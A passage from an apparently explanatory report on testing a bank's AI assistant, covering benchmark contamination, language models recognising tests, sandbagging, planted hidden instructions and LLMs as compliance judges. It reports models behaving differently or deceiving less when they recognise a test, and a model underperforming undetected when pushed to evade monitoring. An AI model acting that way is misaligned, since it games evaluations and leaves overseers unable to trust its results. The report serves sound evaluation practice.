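Removing exact copies of test questions from a model's training data isn't enough to make its scores reliable, because reworded copies can also raise them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded test questions. They found at least one reworded version of every question in one set of programming problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They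 also trained models on reworded questions from half of a reasoning benchmark, at a realistic rate of about four in every 10,000 training items. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In their experiments, such gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks, though one of the comparison tests was so hard for Olmo 3 that it could hardly have shown a gain.

The bank's developers could therefore raise the assistant's score without seeing the secret test files, by training the assistant on very similar ones. Some of that gain would be real, since training on mortgage files should make the assistant better at handling them. But the bank needs to know whether the improvement extends to files from a new branch or a new type of borrower. In China the problem is inherent in the test, because a company that writes its own question bank can also train its model on it.

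A sharp drop on new or altered questions is the clearest sign of leakage or over-tuning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks may be harder, which could explain some of the drop, so testers who use this method should also have people attempt both versions.

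The best protection against leakage is a secret test set that the tester regularly replaces. New questions can still repeat old material, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date doesn't prove a test set is clean. A vendor's statement that it found no leakage is also weak evidence by itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating such a result as limited by the detection method and the auditor's access, so the bank should ask what the vendor searched and how.

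Testers can also check for tuning by holding back a whole source of questions. For the fixed tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. If a model resisted 99% of prompts from the attacker used in training but only 80% of those from the new one, the tester would know the training had worked mainly against one style of attack.

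### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize a test question even if the question has been kept secret. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the older models from the same company.

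These figures show whether models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they think about being tested unprompted. To measure the latter, testers count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported awareness of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 14% of samples. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models faced different tests, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

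More recent models seem to recognize more often that they are being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate of this for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. It also described the rate for Mythos 5 as significant and cautioned that this model didn't always put its awareness into words. In September, the newsletter Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, and that Apollo Research thought this limited the usefulness of its own tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

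It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores, and experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Apollo Research first found that GPT-5 deceived less when it mentioned a test, but the link disappeared within individual test environments. It had appeared in the combined results because some environments produced more recognition and less deception than others.

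Recognising a test therefore doesn't invalidate every pass, but it can make a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose the assistant obeys none of the hidden instructions in 300 files. If every file is informative, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 1%. If the assistant recognised 240 of the files as tests and was more careful with them, only the other 60 are evidence about normal use, and the limit rises to about 5%. The bank might not be able to tell which 60, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

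A model can also perform below its ability in a test, so a low score alone doesn't prove that it lacks a capability. This matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score helps a developer justify a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests that applied this kind of pressure, so they don't show how often the model would underperform unprompted.

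A tester can look for both problems by changing only the apparent purpose of a task and comparing the results. A difference is a warning, but matching results don't rule out a model that recognises both versions as tests. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. The bank's closed mortgage files are real documents, so they probably look less like a test than a list of invented questions would. The bank should plant its hidden instructions in these files, send them through the live system among ordinary work, and keep checking after launch. OpenAI cautions in its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

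### Language models as compliance judges

Some compliance evidence consists of documents, which software can now read too. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge such documents as legal experts do. The researchers had a model write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of imaginary high-risk systems, covering eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and five articles of the EU AI Act. They steered a third of the extracts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches. Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, labelled the extracts, with three scoring each one from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models then scored the same extracts, and the researchers compared each score with the experts' median.

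| Model | Agreement with the experts (1 is perfect) | Average difference from the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.83 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | +0.46 |
| o3 mini | 0.62 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on all but seven extracts. The weakest model, o3 mini, scored 54% of the extracts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower, so a company could get many undeserved passes from it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its upward bias but made its scores less accurate in other respects.

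The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. The worst disagreement was over the risk management of a credit scoring system, which one expert scored 1, meaning a very probable breach, and the other two scored 5. The median is 5, so a model that gave a 5 would have matched the benchmark perfectly despite an objection that a bank's legal department would want to know about.

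The models also assessed only the claims in the documents. If a provider writes that it tested its system on 10,000 representative cases, a language model can't determine from the text whether it did. The researchers warn that developers could tailor their documents to suit an automated judge. Real assessments also involve long exchanges between lawyers, technical staff and regulators, whereas each model read one extract and gave one answer.

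Newer models would probably score higher, but they would have the same limits. The results don't automatically apply to E-23 or Vietnam's AI law, which would need their own extracts and expert labels. For now, the bank could use a language model to find clauses with thin or contradictory evidence and send them to a compliance officer. The bank shouldn't close a clause because of a high score until a person has checked the underlying records.

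### Duties that need human judgement

Some duties, such as assessing conceptual soundness, are hard to automate even with perfect data and a model that behaves the same way in tests as in use. Software can show that a loan-default model relies heavily on the branch code, but a validator has to find out why and decide whether the reason still holds.

Automated tests also cannot show whether human oversight works. Software can check that underwriters can overrule the assistant, and logs can show that they accept 99% of its summaries after an average of eight seconds. That would be a good reason to worry, but longer reviews wouldn't prove that the underwriters are thinking, and a high acceptance rate may mean that the summaries are good. The bank would learn more by planting errors in some summaries and talking to the underwriters who missed them.

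Testing usability also requires real users. An assistant may cite the correct page for every figure, but if underwriters have to open three menus to reach page 63, many won't check it. Watching ten underwriters work through a file could reveal this problem in a morning.

Supporters of automation can reply that software is useful even if it can't do everything, because it frees experts to do the work it can't. It could also save time and money. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment under the EU AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 for each system. Suppose the bank's validators spend 20 days on a model, 12 of them running tests and scoring outputs. If software cuts those 12 days to four, including the time people need to check for grader error, the validators gain eight days for reviewing the design and observing users. They can also use the test results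 to decide where to look, for example if most errors involve self-employed borrowers.

Whether this happens depends on how the bank uses the time saved. It could keep the same team and examine each model more deeply, or cut the team and point to the larger number of tests. A manager under pressure to save money may well choose the second, because a pass rate is easier to put in a report than a validator's doubts about a branch code. An examiner can find out by asking how many days people spent on design review and user observation before and after automation, and what changes that work led to.
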